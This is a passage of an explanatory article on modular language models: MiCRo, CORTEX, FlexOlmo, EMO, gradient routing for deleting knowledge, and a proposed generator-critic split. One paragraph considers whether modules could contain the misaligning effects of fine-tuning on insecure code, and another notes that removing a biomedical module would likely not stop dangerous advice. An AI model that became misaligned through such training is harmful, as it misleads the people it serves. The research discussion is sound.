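The researchers compared MiCRo with two other models trained on the same data: an ordinary model without experts, and a model with the same four copies of each block but no training to give them particular jobs. MiCRo matched or beat both on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The advantage was clearest with the 1-billion-weight Llama model. With the 3-billion-weight model, the differences were statistically significant on only some of the tests.

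Removing the least useful expert raised the scores further. But for the general knowledge and reasoning tests, the researchers report the best result for each group of questions after trying the removals. The best of several results is likely to be partly due to luck, so these gains are probably exaggerated.

MiCRo also behaved somewhat more like people on CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments adapted for language models. Outperforming people counts as a difference from them, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

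Giving the experts brain-like jobs therefore seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. Having four experts does require more memory and computation. Each token passes through only one of the four copies of each block, so this part of the computation is roughly the same as in the ordinary model, but MiCRo has to store all four copies. Each expert also computes its own attention keys and values for all the earlier tokens, including those that went to other experts. An ordinary model with as many weights as all of MiCRo might have outperformed it, but would also have needed more computation per token.

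The separate experts take up extra memory, but they give engineers more control. An engineer can see which expert handled each word, and can push the model towards social or logical answers by leaving only one of those experts active. AlKhamissi and colleagues haven't shown that any of this works in models with more than 3 billion weights, or that engineers can add a fifth expert later. They suggest adding one for intuitive physics. Han and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning had its own neurons, although nobody had designed them.

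### Specialising without extra parts

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) trains an ordinary network to divide into modules, without copying anything. The method splits the network's weights into small groups, such as the weights for one attention head. Each group gets shares, adding up to one, for how far it belongs to a common module and to each of six specialised modules. In the experiments on real text, the specialised modules were for general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning.

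The shares depend on how each subject tries to change the group during training. Let Gₖ be the gradient from subject k, and let cos measure how similar two gradients' directions are, from −1 to 1. The program scores each group as follows:

shared score = average of cos(Gₚ, G_q) over all pairs of subjects

score for subject k = size of Gₖ / total size of all gradients − average of cos(Gₖ, G_q) over the other subjects

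This invented example has only three subjects:

| | Gradient sizes (code, law, medicine) | Similarity of each pair | Shared score | Score for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 4, 4, 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57 |
| Second group | 8, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |

Training on each of the three subjects would change the first group in nearly the same way, so that group moves towards the common module. The second group is useful mainly for code, so it moves towards the code module.

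The shares then determine how much each group learns from an example. For an example about law, the program multiplies each group's gradient by the sum of that group's common share and law share. Suppose a group belongs 88% to code and 2% to each of the other six modules, including the common one. Code examples can change it at 90% of full strength, and examples from any other subject at 4%.

Meng and colleagues compared CORTEX with ordinary training and several other modular designs, using Qwen models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. CORTEX predicted text better than all of these alternatives in ten of twelve comparisons. In each of the twelve, at least one of the other modular designs beat ordinary training. On benchmark questions, CORTEX did better than the leading rival in nine of twelve comparisons. For example, the smaller model's mathematics score rose from 34.1% to 37.5%, while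 the larger model's general knowledge score fell from 67.3% to 66.4%.

The next table converts the effects of removing a module into changes in perplexity, where a higher number means worse predictions.

| Model | Rise in the module's own subject | Average rise in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, artificial tasks | 21% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 0.6% |

The damage is very selective but not very severe. A 17% rise would take Qwen3-8B's average perplexity from about 5.6 to 6.6, and the model could still predict text in that subject quite well. Qwen3 had already learned about law and medicine before CORTEX divided it up, and much of that knowledge presumably remains in the common module. Removing the biomedical module would therefore probably not stop a model from giving dangerous advice.

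CORTEX adds no experts, so it avoids MiCRo's fourfold copying. But it needs a subject label for every training example and has to collect a separate gradient for each subject.

### Modules that don't work like subroutines

The artificial tasks make it easier to examine what a CORTEX module contains. In one task, the model looks up a number for a three-letter key. In another, it adds two numbers. In a third, it looks up two numbers and adds them. A programmer would write the third task by reusing the code for the first two. If CORTEX worked like that, removing either the lookup module or the addition module would also make the model fail the combined task.

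The averages make this unlikely. With six modules, there are 30 ways to remove one module and test a different task. Across these, error (the negative log-likelihood) rose by an average of 0.0064, or about 0.19 in total. Removing a module raised the error on its own task by an average of 0.19. So unless some removals improved other tasks, at most one of the 30 could have been as damaging as a typical removal on the module's own task. There should have been at least four such removals, because another task combines reversing a key with looking it up.

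The combined tasks therefore seem to use either the common module or their own copies of the skills. The "lookup" module contains whatever helped with examples that had that label, and other parts of the model may also be able to look things up.

Sharing still matters, because without a common module the small model's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.6% and its specialised modules became less selective. The loss of selectivity is a little surprising, since one might expect a model with no shared module to specialise more. Perhaps each module then had to hold some general skills, so removing it harmed other tasks as well.

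### Keeping the data apart

A module can be removed cleanly if its training data never changed any other part of the model. FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is built this way. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and shares the expert but not the data. Engineers combine the experts into one mixture. If a newspaper that contributed an expert withdraws permission, they can delete that expert, and with it what the model learned from the newspaper's private archive. Adding the experts improved the public model's performance by an average of 41% in relative terms.

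The drawback of training experts separately is that they can't learn from each other's data. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, argue that fixed subjects chosen by people limit a model's flexibility and overall performance. EMO trains all its experts together, but a document can then affect the attention layers and many experts, so no one can cleanly delete its influence.

Cloud and colleagues introduced a compromise called gradient routing in 2024. An engineer labels some of the data, such as text about viruses, and allows it to update only certain weights, which she later deletes. CORTEX's later update rule is similar in spirit, but it learns from the gradients where the data should go instead of relying on an engineer to decide. Cloud and colleagues found that what the model learns from related unlabelled text also tends to be stored in the chosen weights, so the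 labels don't have to be complete. Researchers at Anthropic developed the idea further in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), where they tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

CORTEX might not have contained the effects of training on insecure code. Every subject probably uses the representation of the assistant's character in a similar way, so the weights behind it would tend to end up in the common module, which code examples can still change. Training only the code experts and freezing everything else would have a better chance of containing the effects. Wang and colleagues tried part of this when they fine-tuned 32 of EMO's experts separately and put them back. The full model improved, but not to the level of the 32 experts on their own. The next step would be to fine-tune the code experts on insecure code, put them back, and ask the model about something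 other than programming.

### Could the same methods build a critic?

All these models divide knowledge by domain or source, and none has a separate critic. MiCRo would probably use its logic expert both to work out a sum and to check it. EMO assigns pools by whole document, and a document can contain both an argument and an assessment of it.

The training methods aren't limited to subject areas. Meng and colleagues count a skill as a possible "domain", and AlKhamissi and colleagues write that their approach could suit any meaningful division of expertise. An engineer could have a language model label each sentence in reasoning chains like R1's as proposing something or checking it. Training on the labelled sentences in MiCRo's three stages might then produce one expert for each role. The engineer could remove each expert in turn to test for a double dissociation between generator and critic,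 a test still missing for ordinary models.

Even if the model passed, its critic might be unreliable. MiCRo's experts start as copies of the same pretrained network, so the critic would inherit the same errors as the expert it checks. Every stage of training also has the same objective, predicting the next token. The critic would therefore learn to imitate what people write when they check their work, whether or not its verdicts were right. To make it more reliable, a developer would have to reward it for verdicts that match an answer key, and keep that reward from changing the other expert's weights.
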